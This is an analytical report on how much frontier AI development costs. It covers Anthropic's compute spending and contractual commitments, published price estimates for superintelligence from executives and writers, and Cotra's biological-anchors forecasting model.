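Anthropic's compute spending rose again in the third quarter of 2026. Josh You (2026), in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for Epoch AI, put it at nearly $10 billion, an annual rate of almost $40 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The research firm Sacra gives the exact third-quarter figure as $9.863 billion, which brings the first nine months of 2026 to $18.8 billion. Josh You estimated that OpenAI's compute spending was growing about threefold a year.

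Part of the rise comes from a higher price for the same computing. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors $5.0 billion of its third-quarter compute came under short-term commitments, which cost "significantly more" than its multi-year contracts. That is about half the quarter's bill. Anthropic said customers wanted more computing than it had, and it expected to use more short-term compute in the near future. Its bill could therefore grow fourfold in a year while its supply of computing grew more slowly.

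Before the filing appeared, Epoch AI used press reports to estimate that Anthropic had spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. The total of $6.8 billion was about 7% below the $7.3 billion that Anthropic later disclosed. OpenAI's 2024 figure is also based on similar press reports, so the close match makes that figure somewhat easier to trust.

The journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's 2025 accounts public, and the Financial Times verified them. They show costs of $34 billion and revenue of $13.07 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Nearly half of the costs went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing. OpenAI committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* (2026). That sum covers serving ChatGPT's users as well as research, so comparing it with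 the $5 billion of R&D compute in 2024 would greatly overstate the growth in research spending.

### Why the totals for Anthropic's commitments differ

The published total for Anthropic's future computing rose from $518 billion to $895.4 billion between September and November 2026, and new contracts account for only part of the increase.

Reuters reported the $518 billion on 29 September, from an earlier, confidential draft of the prospectus. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026), this was the least Anthropic expected to spend over a decade, and about 80% of it was either impossible to cancel or payable whether or not the company used the capacity. In *AI*, a newsletter post of 21 October about a draft of the prospectus, Parekh (2026) reached $750 billion, including up to $150 billion of deals that Anthropic was still negotiating.

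The public filing of 26 October described the main contracts but left the total blank. MarketWatch added them up to as much as $807 billion, and Tom's Hardware got $782 billion to $807 billion from nine arrangements. Some of the nine amounts were minimum payments, some were upper limits, and one was Anthropic's own estimate of $125 billion to $150 billion for Google-designed chips that suppliers would deliver from 2028 to 2031.

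Anthropic left its table of contractual obligations empty in its first confidential draft, in five amendments to that draft and in the October filing, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). It changed the table's categories over the same months. The November amendment gave a total of about $895.4 billion for purchase commitments and leases, including contracts signed after September. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic may pay under arrangements with no fixed sum.

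| Total | Who published it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | Reuters, 29 September | The least Anthropic expected to spend over a decade, from a confidential draft |
| Up to $750 billion | Parekh, 21 October | Contracts in a draft, plus up to $150 billion still under negotiation |
| $782 billion to $807 billion | Tom's Hardware, after the October filing | Contracts named in the filing, mixing minimums, upper limits and an estimate |
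| $895.4 billion | Anthropic, 2 November | Signed purchase commitments and leases |
| $1.05 trillion to $1.07 trillion | Sum of Anthropic's figures | The $895.4 billion plus possible payments with no fixed sum |

The Tom's Hardware total of about $800 billion and Anthropic's own figure of $895.4 billion overlap less than their similar size suggests. Without the estimate for chips due from 2028 to 2031, the Tom's Hardware total is $657 billion, $238 billion below Anthropic's. The October filing mentioned other deals without describing them, and these may account for much of the gap. Anthropic also raised its commitment to Google by about $7 billion between the two filings.

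### Why a commitment is neither spending nor a price

Anthropic records a computing expense when a supplier makes the capacity available, which for some of these contracts will be years from now. It expects more than $70 billion of the commitments to fall within the next 12 months, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). About $447.5 billion falls before December 2030, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026), and nearly all the rest falls between 2031 and 2045.

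A laboratory may never pay some of the money it commits. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, but either company could end the deal on 90 days' notice, according to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026). The full three years would cost about $45 billion, while 90 days would cost less than $4 billion.

The arrangement has grown since then, and Tom's Hardware puts its total at up to $120.5 billion. Anthropic can give notice once initial periods end in January and March 2027. If it did so as soon as possible, it would pay at most about $22 billion from December 2026 onwards, at the full rate of $3.1 billion a month. Anthropic can leave its contracts with Google and Amazon only if the supplier breaks them.

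These totals don't measure the cost of superintelligence, because no contract ties a payment to any capability. If Anthropic built ASI at the end of 2028, most of the $895.4 billion would still be unpaid, so it could not have been part of the cost. Anthropic would owe the binding part even if it never built ASI. The totals also leave out staff and any short-term computing that Anthropic has yet to order. They are better evidence of how much computing the company thinks it can sell. Dario Amodei acknowledged in a podcast interview cited by the Hindustan Times that the contracts could ruin the company if it has guessed wrong.

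### What the accounts leave out or blur

Cost estimates based on a laboratory's adjusted results leave out pay in company shares, though the laboratory would lose its researchers if it stopped paying them that way. For the third quarter, Anthropic reported an operating loss of $567 million and an "adjusted" operating profit of $2.5 billion, which excludes stock pay and charitable contributions. Matching donations account for $2.0 billion of the roughly $3.1 billion difference. The remaining $1.1 billion is presumably mostly stock pay, and is about a ninth of that quarter's compute bill.

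In Epoch AI's breakdown, staff made up 15% of total costs at MiniMax and 23% at Z.ai, including stock pay. AI is beginning to make staff and compute costs harder to separate, because when Claude does work that an engineer would once have done, the expense is counted as compute. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026).

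Denain and Wu counted only final runs for models that a company released, so they left out any it trained and served to customers privately. They don't think this changes the result much, because such models were probably built from the released ones with a little extra training. But a company may also train a large model, judge it too weak or too dangerous, and shelve it. That run would count as R&D and lower the apparent share of final runs.

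Outsiders cannot tell how much of a laboratory's research spending goes to safety and security. Tests for dangerous behaviour and work on making models follow instructions reliably use the same chips as other research. Whether to count this work depends on how superintelligence is defined. One that its owner could control might cost a good deal more than one that only scored well on tests. Anthropic has warned investors that its models may soon speed up its research enough to meet a threshold in its safety policy. Rijo describes this threshold as a trigger for extra safety rules. Faster research should make each result cheaper, but the extra rules would presumably add to spending.

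Suppliers also bear some of the cost and risk. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and Google about $23 billion, according to the Hindustan Times, and both also rent computing to it. Adding their investments to Anthropic's compute bill would count some of the money twice, since part of it returns to them as rent. Broadcom's guarantee on the debt behind Anthropic's chips does not appear as a payment, but it probably lowered the rent. Anthropic's own bonds are rated one notch below investment grade, according to thezvi, so lenders would probably have charged more without the guarantee.

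This kind of support matters more as projects grow. The largest laboratories are planning infrastructure that costs far more than their current profits and possibly more than they can raise on their own, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026).

Every laboratory uses published methods that universities and rival companies developed and paid for, and the cost of that research never appears in the laboratory's own accounts. Its staff also learned from earlier models which experiments to skip, and they apply that knowledge to the next project at no recorded cost.

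Company accounts also include expenses that have little to do with building a more capable model. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $3.2 billion on sales, marketing and partnerships, including fees to the cloud companies that resell Claude. Treating its total costs as the cost of pursuing ASI would include those fees and its donation matching.

### Counting from the founding or from today

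How much past spending to count depends on who is using the estimate. An investor deciding whether to fund the next model should ignore money already spent, since it is gone either way. A government starting from nothing would have to pay to develop the experience that existing laboratories already have, except for what it could hire, license or copy.

The faster a company's spending grows, the less the starting date affects the total. If yearly spending grows by a constant factor *g*, all the earlier years together come to 1 ÷ (*g* − 1) times the latest year, which is a third at fourfold growth and half at threefold. Anthropic's figures roughly fit this pattern. If the last quarter of 2026 costs as much as the third, the year's compute will come to about $28.7 billion, while 2023 and 2025 together cost $7.7 billion. Constant growth between those two years would put 2024 at about $1.8 billion,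 bringing the earlier years to about a third of 2026.

Past spending makes up a larger share of the total if growth slows. If spending grows 1.5-fold a year, the earlier years add up to twice the latest one. Someone who expects superintelligence after another decade of fairly steady budgets therefore has to decide whether to count the whole decade, which could triple the estimated cost.

Revenue makes the total even harder to define. By the end of June 2026 Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion, so it had used about $9.4 billion of its investors' money since its founding. But it had spent at least $16.7 billion on compute alone, excluding 2024, and its customers had paid it about $21 billion. Its accumulated deficit was $132.9 billion, but $113.2 billion of that came mainly from the rising value of notes that investors can exchange for shares. All of these figures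 are correct, and a journalist could present any of them as what Anthropic has spent so far in pursuit of superintelligence.

Anthropic then sold about 956 million new shares at $83 each, according to its 18 November announcement (Anthropic, 2026). The sale raised about $79 billion before fees. Together with the company's existing cash and its customers' payments, that should cover the roughly $70 billion of commitments due over the next year. A newcomer with nothing to sell would have to raise the full cost of its research from investors.

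## Who has put a price on superintelligence, and on what basis?

Several executives, investors and writers have put a figure on superintelligence itself, or on the race to build it. Masayoshi Son of SoftBank has done so most directly, and more than once. Company accounts record only what laboratories have spent or promised to spend.

### Son's $9 trillion

At the Future Investment Initiative, an investors' conference in Riyadh, Son predicted on 29 October 2024 that ASI would arrive by 2035 and need 400 gigawatts of data-centre power, 200 million chips and $9 trillion of cumulative capital expenditure. (A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) TelecomTalk's *Expect Artificial Super Intelligence by 2035, Says SoftBank CEO* quotes him as saying that the sum was "not too big; maybe too small".

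Wallstreetcn's *Super AI will be 10,000 times smarter than the human brain* (2024) includes a transcript of the interview, translated back into English. In it Son starts from the view of the most negative critics, who think ASI will change only 5% of things within ten years, and asks how much investment even that would need. His answer is the 400 gigawatts and the $9 trillion. The money would buy enough machines to use ASI across about 5% of the economy. Son did not say how many of those machines it would take to build the first ASI.

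SoftBank's CEO, Masayoshi Son, justified the $9 trillion investment by its expected return. He estimated that if ASI replaced 5% of GDP in ten years, it could bring in $4 trillion of profit a year. Techzine's *Nine trillion dollar investment in ‘Super-AI’ isn’t that much, says SoftBank CEO* gives a yearly profit of $1 trillion and says he expected four companies to take most of it, so he may have meant $1 trillion each. Techzine also reports that he expected mature AI to earn as much every year as the whole investment had cost. If $9 trillion is 5% of the world economy, the whole economy would be $180 trillion, up from about $110 trillion in 2024. Growth of 5% a year in dollar terms would reach that in about ten years, so the return is at least possible if ASI is built.

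Son mentioned a much smaller sum in the same interview. When the interviewer, Richard Quest of CNN, asked how to stop people who want to build dangerous AI, Son replied that a bad actor would have to invest hundreds of billions of dollars in a superintelligence and couldn't raise the money. *SoftBank's Son says artificial super intelligence to exist by 2035* (Bridge, 2024), a Reuters report on the speech, gave the investment required for ASI as hundreds of billions. That is at most a tenth of $9 trillion, and it is the closest Son came to a price for building one ASI. He didn't explain how he reached the figure, and an improvised answer about bad actors is weak evidence.

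Several reports also misreported the larger figure. Bridge gave the capital expenditure as "$900 trillion", while Wallstreetcn put $900 billion in its headline and $9 trillion in the transcript below it.

### Dividing the total by the chips

Son must have meant $9 trillion, because that works out to $45,000 a chip for 200 million chips, and an AI chip with its share of the server and network cost something like $50,000 at the time. The $900 trillion version would make each chip cost $4.5 million, and the $900 billion version $4,500.

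The power figure is also plausible. Dividing 400 gigawatts by 200 million chips gives 2 kilowatts per chip. Nvidia's newest racks in late 2024 drew about 120 kilowatts for 72 chips, or 1.7 kilowatts per chip before cooling.

Son's numbers work out to $22.5 billion per gigawatt, which looks less realistic, since estimates from a year later were $50 billion to $80 billion. At those rates, 400 gigawatts would cost $20 trillion to $32 trillion. His $9 trillion may cover the chips, servers and network but not most of the buildings and power supply, or he may have expected hardware to get much cheaper.

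He also described 400 gigawatts as more than the total power of the United States, but American power stations produce a little under 500 gigawatts on average, so it would be about four-fifths of their output. Goldman Sachs put the power use of all the world's data centres in 2025 at about 55 gigawatts, with AI taking 14% of it, or nearly 8 gigawatts. Son's fleet would use about 50 times that AI figure.

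These checks test only the cost and power per chip, not the number of chips. A plan for 2 million chips costing $90 billion and drawing 4 gigawatts would also pass, because it works out to the same $45,000 and 2 kilowatts per chip. Son's claim about superintelligence depends on the number of chips, but he did not explain how he arrived at 200 million or how that number relates to his definition of ASI as 10,000 times smarter than a human brain.

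Son had a lot to gain if people believed his forecast. SoftBank owned most of Arm, a chip designer that was preparing its first AI chip. Son also used the forecast to argue that investors undervalued Nvidia. According to Fortune, he had told shareholders a few months earlier that he was born to realise ASI and that it was his "only focus".

### Five trillion dollars a year

Son raised his estimate on 14 July 2026, at SoftBank's annual corporate event in Tokyo. Ono (2026), in *‘Those who condemn AI are themselves spitting upward’*, reported the new figure as almost $5 trillion a year worldwide for more data centres, chips, energy systems and other infrastructure. The Next Web's *Masayoshi Son says AI will cost $5tn a year by 2040* gives 2040 as the date for that spending and reports that he did not explain how he reached the figure.

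This is a yearly figure, while the $9 trillion was a total for roughly a decade, or about $0.9 trillion a year, so the yearly rate has risen more than fivefold. The power forecast also rose, from 400 gigawatts by 2035 to 3,000 gigawatts by 2040.

Son again justified the cost by what AI would earn. If AI revenue reached 20% of global GDP by 2040, he said, $5 trillion a year would be "a rounding error". World output is now about $120 trillion, and 20% of that is $24 trillion, so the spending would take about a fifth of the revenue. If the economy doubled by 2040, it would take about a tenth. Investors could accept either ratio, but Son assumes the 20% share, which is the most doubtful part of his argument.

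Spending $5 trillion a year is not far-fetched. Gartner forecasts $1.43 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure in 2026, and growth of about 9% a year would take that to $5 trillion by 2040. It is harder to believe that $5 trillion would be enough. If chips and their data centres lasted five years, a 3,000-gigawatt fleet would need 600 new gigawatts every year. The budget would allow about $8 billion for each, a sixth to a tenth of what a gigawatt cost in 2025.

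According to The Next Web, Son described three terawatts as 1.8 times the world's current power consumption. The world generates about 3.5 terawatts of electricity on average, so that comparison is also wrong unless he was measuring something else.

By then SoftBank had invested $34.6 billion in OpenAI, according to Ono. The Next Web expected SoftBank's total to pass $60 billion by the end of 2026, partly funded by a $40 billion bridge loan. Son gave the $5 trillion figure in a speech in which he dismissed talk of an AI bubble as absurd. If he were wrong, SoftBank's lenders and shareholders would be among the first to lose money.

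### Altman's reported $7 trillion

The other famous sum in the trillions is the $5 trillion to $7 trillion that Sam Altman was seeking, according to an unnamed source in a February 2024 Wall Street Journal report. He had been pitching wealthy governments and investors on a plan to expand the world's supply of AI chips, according to Axios' *What Sam Altman's chimerical trillions say about AI hype* (2024). The money would have gone into the industry that makes chips for everyone, so it is even less a measure of the cost of building ASI than Son's total.

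Axios called such numbers preposterous. It calculated that the upper figure, $7 trillion, was 219 times what TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, spent on plant and equipment in 2023, and 206 times the inflation-adjusted cost of the Manhattan Project. At the 4% the US government was paying, interest would have been $280 billion a year. Axios also thought a shortage of people able to build chip factories would stop the plan before a shortage of money did.

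Altman's first public response didn't dispute the $7 trillion figure. He told critics on X that they could work to secure the future or write newsletters about why the effort would fail, Fortune (2024) reported. Later that month, at an Intel event, he denied having given the figure. He blamed an anonymous source and said that the number was not known, according to Fierce Electronics. He did say that the world would need a lot of compute.

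By August 2025, according to Axios, Altman was talking openly about spending trillions, this time on OpenAI's own products and services, with ChatGPT at the centre. The Deep Dive's *Altman Waves Off Critics On OpenAI’s $1.4T Spending Commitments* reports that he defended the company's promises to suppliers by pointing to its fast-rising revenue. Altman has an obvious interest in plentiful chips and confident investors, but he did not name a price for superintelligence in any of these episodes.

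### Two prices from trend lines

The blogger Scott Alexander worked out how AI could come to need $7 trillion, which Altman had not done. His post on Astral Codex Ten, which he called very rough, starts from the training costs of OpenAI's models: about $40,000 for GPT-2, $4 million for GPT-3 and $100 million for GPT-4. For GPT-5 he used an "extremely unreliable" estimate of $2.5 billion. Each model had cost 25 to 100 times as much as the one before, so he assumed a factor of 30 for later models. GPT-6 would then cost $75 billion and GPT-7 about $2 trillion.

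Alexander checked the estimate against physical limits. If GPT-4 used about one two-thousandth of the world's computing power for six months, and each new model needed 30 times as much as the last, GPT-7 would need 15 times as many computers as exist. Allowing for five years of growth in computing between models reduced that to a third of the world's computers. GPT-7 would also need far more text than people have written, and as much electricity as fifteen of China's Three Gorges Dam, the world's largest power station. Alexander thought GPT-8 would be impossible unless GPT-7 was superintelligent and helped to build it.

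Alexander's $2 trillion is the price of training one model, so it is closer than Son's or Altman's figure to the cost of reaching a capability. But he did not argue that superintelligence would appear at GPT-7, and growth in training costs has slowed since he wrote. No published estimate for a single run has reached $1 billion. OpenAI has since released models called GPT-5 and GPT-6, though Alexander had warned that his GPT numbers referred to jumps in scale, whatever the company called its models.

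He also pointed out that the price depends on how good the models built along the way are. If a new model is good enough to attract more investment, or to make chip factories and power plants cheaper to build, the next one becomes affordable. If it disappoints, nobody pays for its successor and progress slows.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most detailed argument of this kind in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He projected that the largest training clusters would keep growing, with compute rising roughly threefold a year.

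| Year | Chips, counted as H100s | Cost of the cluster | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (GPT-4) | 10,000 | About $500 million | 10 megawatts |
| 2024 | 100,000 | Billions | 100 megawatts |
| 2026 | 1 million | Tens of billions | 1 gigawatt |
| 2028 | 10 million | Hundreds of billions | 10 gigawatts |
| 2030 | 100 million | Over $1 trillion | 100 gigawatts |

These figures are round powers of ten, so an error of a factor of two or three in either direction would hardly show. The bottom row is the one people call his "trillion-dollar cluster".

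He thought models able to do the work of an AI researcher were plausible by 2027, because algorithmic efficiency was improving about as fast as compute was growing and developers were getting better at drawing out what their models could do. Companies would then run very large numbers of automated researchers, which might fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less, and ASI would follow. On that timetable, the biggest cluster would cost between tens and hundreds of billions of dollars when ASI arrived. The trillion-dollar cluster might come afterwards, and he did not say that superintelligence itself would cost that much.

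The cost of a cluster would have to grow about 2.6-fold a year to go from $500 million to $1 trillion in eight years, which is close to the growth rate for training runs up to 2023. If it only doubled each year, as the cost of the most expensive runs has since GPT-4, a 2030 cluster would cost about $130 billion. But total spending has grown faster than the cost of single runs, so slow growth in the cost of runs does not prove that clusters are falling behind the 2.6-fold pace.

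Aschenbrenner shows how he reached his figure, which makes it more useful than Son's even if it turns out to be wrong. He too had money at stake, having founded an investment firm focused on AGI.

### Suleyman's hundreds of billions

In December 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft's AI division, said on the podcast Moonshots (2025) that one company would need "hundreds of billions of dollars to keep up at the frontier" over the next five to ten years. He had just mentioned the prices companies were paying for individual researchers, so he presumably meant to include staff as well as compute. He gave no breakdown.

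Suleyman's estimate covers a wide range, from $20 billion a year ($200 billion over ten years) to $180 billion a year ($900 billion over five). Anthropic was spending almost $40 billion a year on compute alone by the third quarter of 2026, so the estimate amounts to a forecast that current budgets will continue or grow.

It is also the price of staying competitive, and a company could pay the hundreds of billions and still not have ASI. In the same conversation, Suleyman defined superintelligence as AI that performs all tasks better than all humans combined and can keep improving itself, a far higher standard than beating the best individual at each task. Asked when it would arrive, he said he didn't know.

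One of the hosts suggested that start-ups with valuations of $20 billion or $50 billion therefore had "no chance". Suleyman said it depended, because if AI began to improve itself very quickly, "lots of people can get there simultaneously". In that case, being first might cost hundreds of billions of dollars and being second much less.

Suleyman has reason to be careful about costs because he has misjudged them before. Before joining Microsoft he co-founded Inflection, which raised $1.5 billion with a team of about 25 and built a cluster of about 15,000 H100 chips, growing towards 22,000. Then Meta released its Llama models for anyone to use, so newer companies could start from those and avoid most of the expense. Suleyman said he had "totally" failed to predict how cheap AI would become and that large companies would give away models that had cost so much to train.

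Microsoft had set up a superintelligence team under him the month before, and he declined to tell Fortune (2025) how many chips it had. On the podcast he said there was "a structural advantage" in being inside a big company. Windows Central's *Microsoft’s AI leadership warns that building more advanced AI could require* presented his figure as a rough idea of what keeping up might cost. The figure is also a good argument for Microsoft's position, because few other organisations could pay that much.

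### Krishna's $8 trillion

Arvind Krishna, the chief executive of IBM, argued on the Decoder podcast that the spending on data centres made no sense (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). He said that a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $80 billion to build and equip, and that one company planning 20 to 30 gigawatts would spend $1.5 trillion. All the companies together might add about 100 gigawatts, which would cost $8 trillion. Krishna said that investors would need roughly $800 billion of profit a year just to cover the interest.

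Krishna based the sum on today's costs because "anything in the future is speculative", according to a passage quoted on the blog poppastring. The method is easy to follow, but some of the numbers are imprecise. Twenty to thirty gigawatts at $80 billion each would cost $1.6 trillion to $2.4 trillion, so $1.5 trillion is below that range. The trade publication IT Jungle (2025) said that $80 billion a gigawatt seemed a bit high, reported hearing $50 billion, and suggested that Krishna's figure might include years of electricity. At $50 billion a gigawatt, the 100 gigawatts would cost $5 trillion.

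The $800 billion is 10% of $8 trillion, which is a high rate for interest alone. But it leaves out the cost of replacing the equipment, which Krishna said would be obsolete in five years, so his own assumptions support a stronger case against the spending than his figure does. Replacing all $8 trillion every five years would cost another $1.6 trillion a year. If about a third of the money went on buildings, power and cooling, which last much longer, the extra cost would be nearer $1 trillion a year.

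Unit costs alone account for a good deal of the disagreement among these forecasts. The table prices the same 100 gigawatts at four rates.

| Whose rate | Per gigawatt | 100 gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, for 2030 | Over $10 billion | Over $1 trillion |
| Son, 2024 | $22.5 billion | $2.25 trillion |
| The lower estimate that IT Jungle had heard, 2025 | $50 billion | $5 trillion |
| Krishna, 2025 | $80 billion | $8 trillion |

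Aschenbrenner's rate is low partly because he expected the price of computing to fall. If it falls as far as he expected, newer chips will probably also do more work per watt, and his 100 million H100-equivalents may need less than 100 gigawatts.

Krishna did not think that spending the $8 trillion would produce AGI, let alone ASI. He put the chance of reaching AGI with current technology at 1% at most and expected it to take other technologies as well. The Verge's *Why IBM CEO Arvind Krishna is still hiring humans in the AI era* describes how IBM sells mainly to businesses and has bet heavily on quantum computing, so it would benefit if others came to share his doubts. In a later interview with Masters of Scale, he predicted that the large models would become interchangeable commodities and that their makers would have to charge much more to justify the investment.

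### The figures side by side

Deutsche Bank's forecast is close in size to Krishna's. The bank expected the largest cloud companies to spend a total of $4 trillion on AI data centres through 2030, ten times the inflation-adjusted cost of the Apollo moon programme, according to Fortune (2025).

| Who and when | Sum | What the money would buy | Price of the first ASI? | Working shown | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
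| Altman, as reported, February 2024 | $5 trillion to $7 trillion | More chip supply for the world | No | None, and he denied the figure | OpenAI needs the chips |
| Alexander, February 2024 | About $2 trillion | Training one model, two generations after GPT-5 | Only if that model turned out to be ASI | Yes, a rough trend | None apparent |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Over $1 trillion | One training cluster in 2030 | Perhaps too high, since he expected ASI to come from faster algorithms | Yes, trend lines | Runs an AI investment firm |
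| Son, October 2024 | $9 trillion in total | Data centres and chips for ASI across 5% of the economy | No | None | Arm's chip business |
| Son, same interview | Hundreds of billions | A superintelligence built by a bad actor | Yes, loosely | None | Arm's chip business |
| Deutsche Bank, 2025 | $4 trillion through 2030 | Cloud companies' AI data centres | No | None in Fortune's account | Serves investors |
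| Krishna, December 2025 | $8 trillion | 100 gigawatts of data centres | No | Yes, a multiplication | IBM has other bets |
| Suleyman, December 2025 | Hundreds of billions over 5 to 10 years | One company's place at the frontier | Only if the frontier reaches ASI in that time | None | Runs Microsoft's superintelligence team |
| Son, July 2026 | Almost $5 trillion a year by 2040 | The world's data centres, chips and energy for AI | No | None | A large stake in OpenAI |

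Most of the estimates in the trillions are for infrastructure that would serve the whole economy. The two in the hundreds of billions are for a single builder or company, and neither includes its calculations.

Building AI infrastructure overlaps with the pursuit of ASI, which is one reason journalists and executives conflate them. In August 2026 Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, told a summit at Berkeley that AI which improves itself was becoming a key part of the case for investing. He admitted that AI revenue did not yet sustain the industry's capital spending, according to The Next Web's *A DeepMind exec finally said what the trillion-dollar AI spend is for*. By his account, part of the up to $205 billion that Google's parent, Alphabet, planned to spend in 2026 is a bet on something like ASI. But the same money also supports Google's cloud business, whose revenue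 had just grown 82% in a quarter. Alphabet would need to separate the two before anyone could call its budget, or a share of it, the price of superintelligence.

### Governments and academic research

These sums come from company chiefs, a bank, an investor and a blogger, and none comes from a government or a peer-reviewed study. Official bodies do publish related forecasts. In April 2025, for example, the International Energy Agency projected that the world's data centres would use about 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, an average of 108 gigawatts for computing of every kind. That figure is a useful comparison for Son's 400 gigawatts of AI five years later, but the agency was not estimating the cost of ASI.

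Researchers have mostly avoided the question too. The paper by Genewein and colleagues has long sections on routes to ASI and their bottlenecks, but none on cost. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has remarked that someone might one day build superintelligence on a laptop, which is a guess about the eventual price. The more careful academic work either estimates the cost of existing models, as Cottier and colleagues did, or forecasts how much computing a given capability will need without converting that into a cost.

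## How do forecasting models turn a capability into a sum of money?

Converting a compute forecast into dollars takes one division. Several researchers have built models that supply the numbers for it, though most of them wanted a date rather than a price. They start with the FLOP needed to train a system with some capability, using the methods of a base year. Then they allow for cheaper chips and better methods:

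cost in dollars = FLOP required ÷ (FLOP per dollar × gain in algorithmic efficiency)

Forecasting models calculate FLOP per dollar from the same chip speeds, utilisation and rents that analysts use to price existing AI models. They measure gains in algorithmic efficiency from a base year, so a tenfold gain means that the capability needs a tenth of the FLOP it needed then. Finally, they compare the falling cost with the most that anyone would pay, which rises over time. The capability becomes affordable in the year when the two meet, and its implied price is the cost in that year.

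### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Open Philanthropy, a foundation with a strong interest in AI safety, asked its researcher Ajeya Cotra when human-level AI would arrive, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. Her 2020 report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimates how many FLOP it would take to train transformative AI (TAI). In its summary of the report, Epoch AI defines TAI as a single model that, running in many copies, would affect the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. ASI would probably meet that definition, but something weaker might too, so ASI could need more FLOP than she estimated.

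Nobody had trained such a model, so she looked for comparisons in biology. Her *lifetime anchor* is the computing a human brain does from birth to age 32. At 10¹⁵ FLOP a second for a billion seconds, that is 10²⁴ FLOP. She thought AI would learn much less efficiently than a child, partly because GPT-3 had already been trained on as much text as a person could read in about 100 lifetimes, so she set the middle estimate a thousand times higher.

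She then gave no probability to anything below 10²³ FLOP and reduced the probability of everything up to 10²⁷, which removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's range. The largest training run of 2019, for DeepMind's game-playing system AlphaStar, took about 10²³ FLOP and cost about $1 million. If so little computing were enough, some company would already have built a transformative model.

The *evolution anchor* is an estimate of the computation done by every animal brain since neurons appeared. Cotra assumed 10¹⁶ seconds of evolution and 10²¹ animals alive at any time, each with a nervous system like a nematode worm's that does 10,000 FLOP a second. That comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP. She spent less time on this anchor than on any of the others.

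Three *neural network* hypotheses take only the brain's speed from biology and get the rest from how existing AI models learn:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of FLOP the model does in a "subjective second", the time in which it handles as much data as a person does in one second. She set F at about 10¹⁶, ten times her central estimate for the brain. P is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10¹⁴. K and α determine how many examples a model of a given size needs.

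H, the *effective horizon*, is the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better. Feedback is almost immediate when a model is trained to predict the next word, but it may come only at the end of each attempt when the model has to learn how to master a new skill over months. Cotra thought anything from one second to several years plausible, and called H her biggest source of uncertainty. The FLOP needed is proportional to H, so a horizon a thousand times longer needs about a thousand times more FLOP.

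The last hypothesis, the *genome anchor*, also assumes the brain's speed and long horizons, but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

The table lists her probability for each hypothesis and the median FLOP from Epoch AI's summary. The dollar column converts FLOP at AlphaStar's price, which works out to 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar.

| Hypothesis | Probability | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Cost at 2020 prices |
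|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | 5% | 10²⁸ | $100 billion |
| Neural network, short horizon | 20% | 10³² | $1,000 trillion |
| Genome anchor | 10% | 10³³ | $10,000 trillion |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ | $300,000 trillion |
| Neural network, long horizon | 15% | 10³⁷ | $100 million trillion |
| Evolution anchor | 10% | 10⁴¹ | $1 trillion trillion |
| More than any of these | 10% | Unknown | Unknown |

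In 2020, only the lifetime anchor gave a cost that anyone could have funded. The short-horizon figure is more than eight times the world's current annual output. The median for the most expensive hypothesis is ten trillion times the median for the cheapest, and each median is the middle of a range that spans many powers of ten.

The rest of the model brings these sums down. According to Epoch AI, Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years until it had fallen a millionfold. Algorithmic efficiency would double every two to three years, up to a limit that depended on the hypothesis. The budget for the largest training run would start at $1 billion in 2025 and double every two years until it reached 1% of the output of the largest economy. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* puts 1% of US output in 2021 at $233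 billion, which her budget would reach in about 2041.

Under the medium-horizon hypothesis, if efficiency doubled every three years, computing would be about 1,800 times cheaper by 2047 than in 2020 and methods about 500 times more efficient. The cost would then have fallen from $300,000 trillion to about $330 billion. If the US economy had grown 3% a year since 2021, 1% of its output would be about $500 billion, enough to pay for the run. Her median across all the hypotheses was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

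Her model therefore implies a price of a few hundred billion dollars for transformative AI around the middle of the century. She gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, when her budget for the largest run is only about $6 billion, so the final run would have to cost less than that if it arrived so early. These sums leave out experiments and staff, which at existing laboratories cost several times as much as the final runs.

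### Which of her inputs held up

Her forecast of the price of computing was very close to the current estimate. Halving the 2020 price every two and a half years gives 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2025. An H800 chip rented at $2 an hour, with a utilisation of 0.25, now gives about 4.5 × 10¹⁷, though the plausible range runs from under 2 × 10¹⁷ to over 8 × 10¹⁷.

Her budget forecast was also about right. She expected a $1 billion run in 2025, and Grok 4, the most expensive run from that year that outsiders have estimated, cost about half as much. People with excellent forecasting records did much worse. In a 2022 tournament, the XPT, the median "superforecaster" expected the largest run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million. GPT-4, released in 2023, cost about $40 million.

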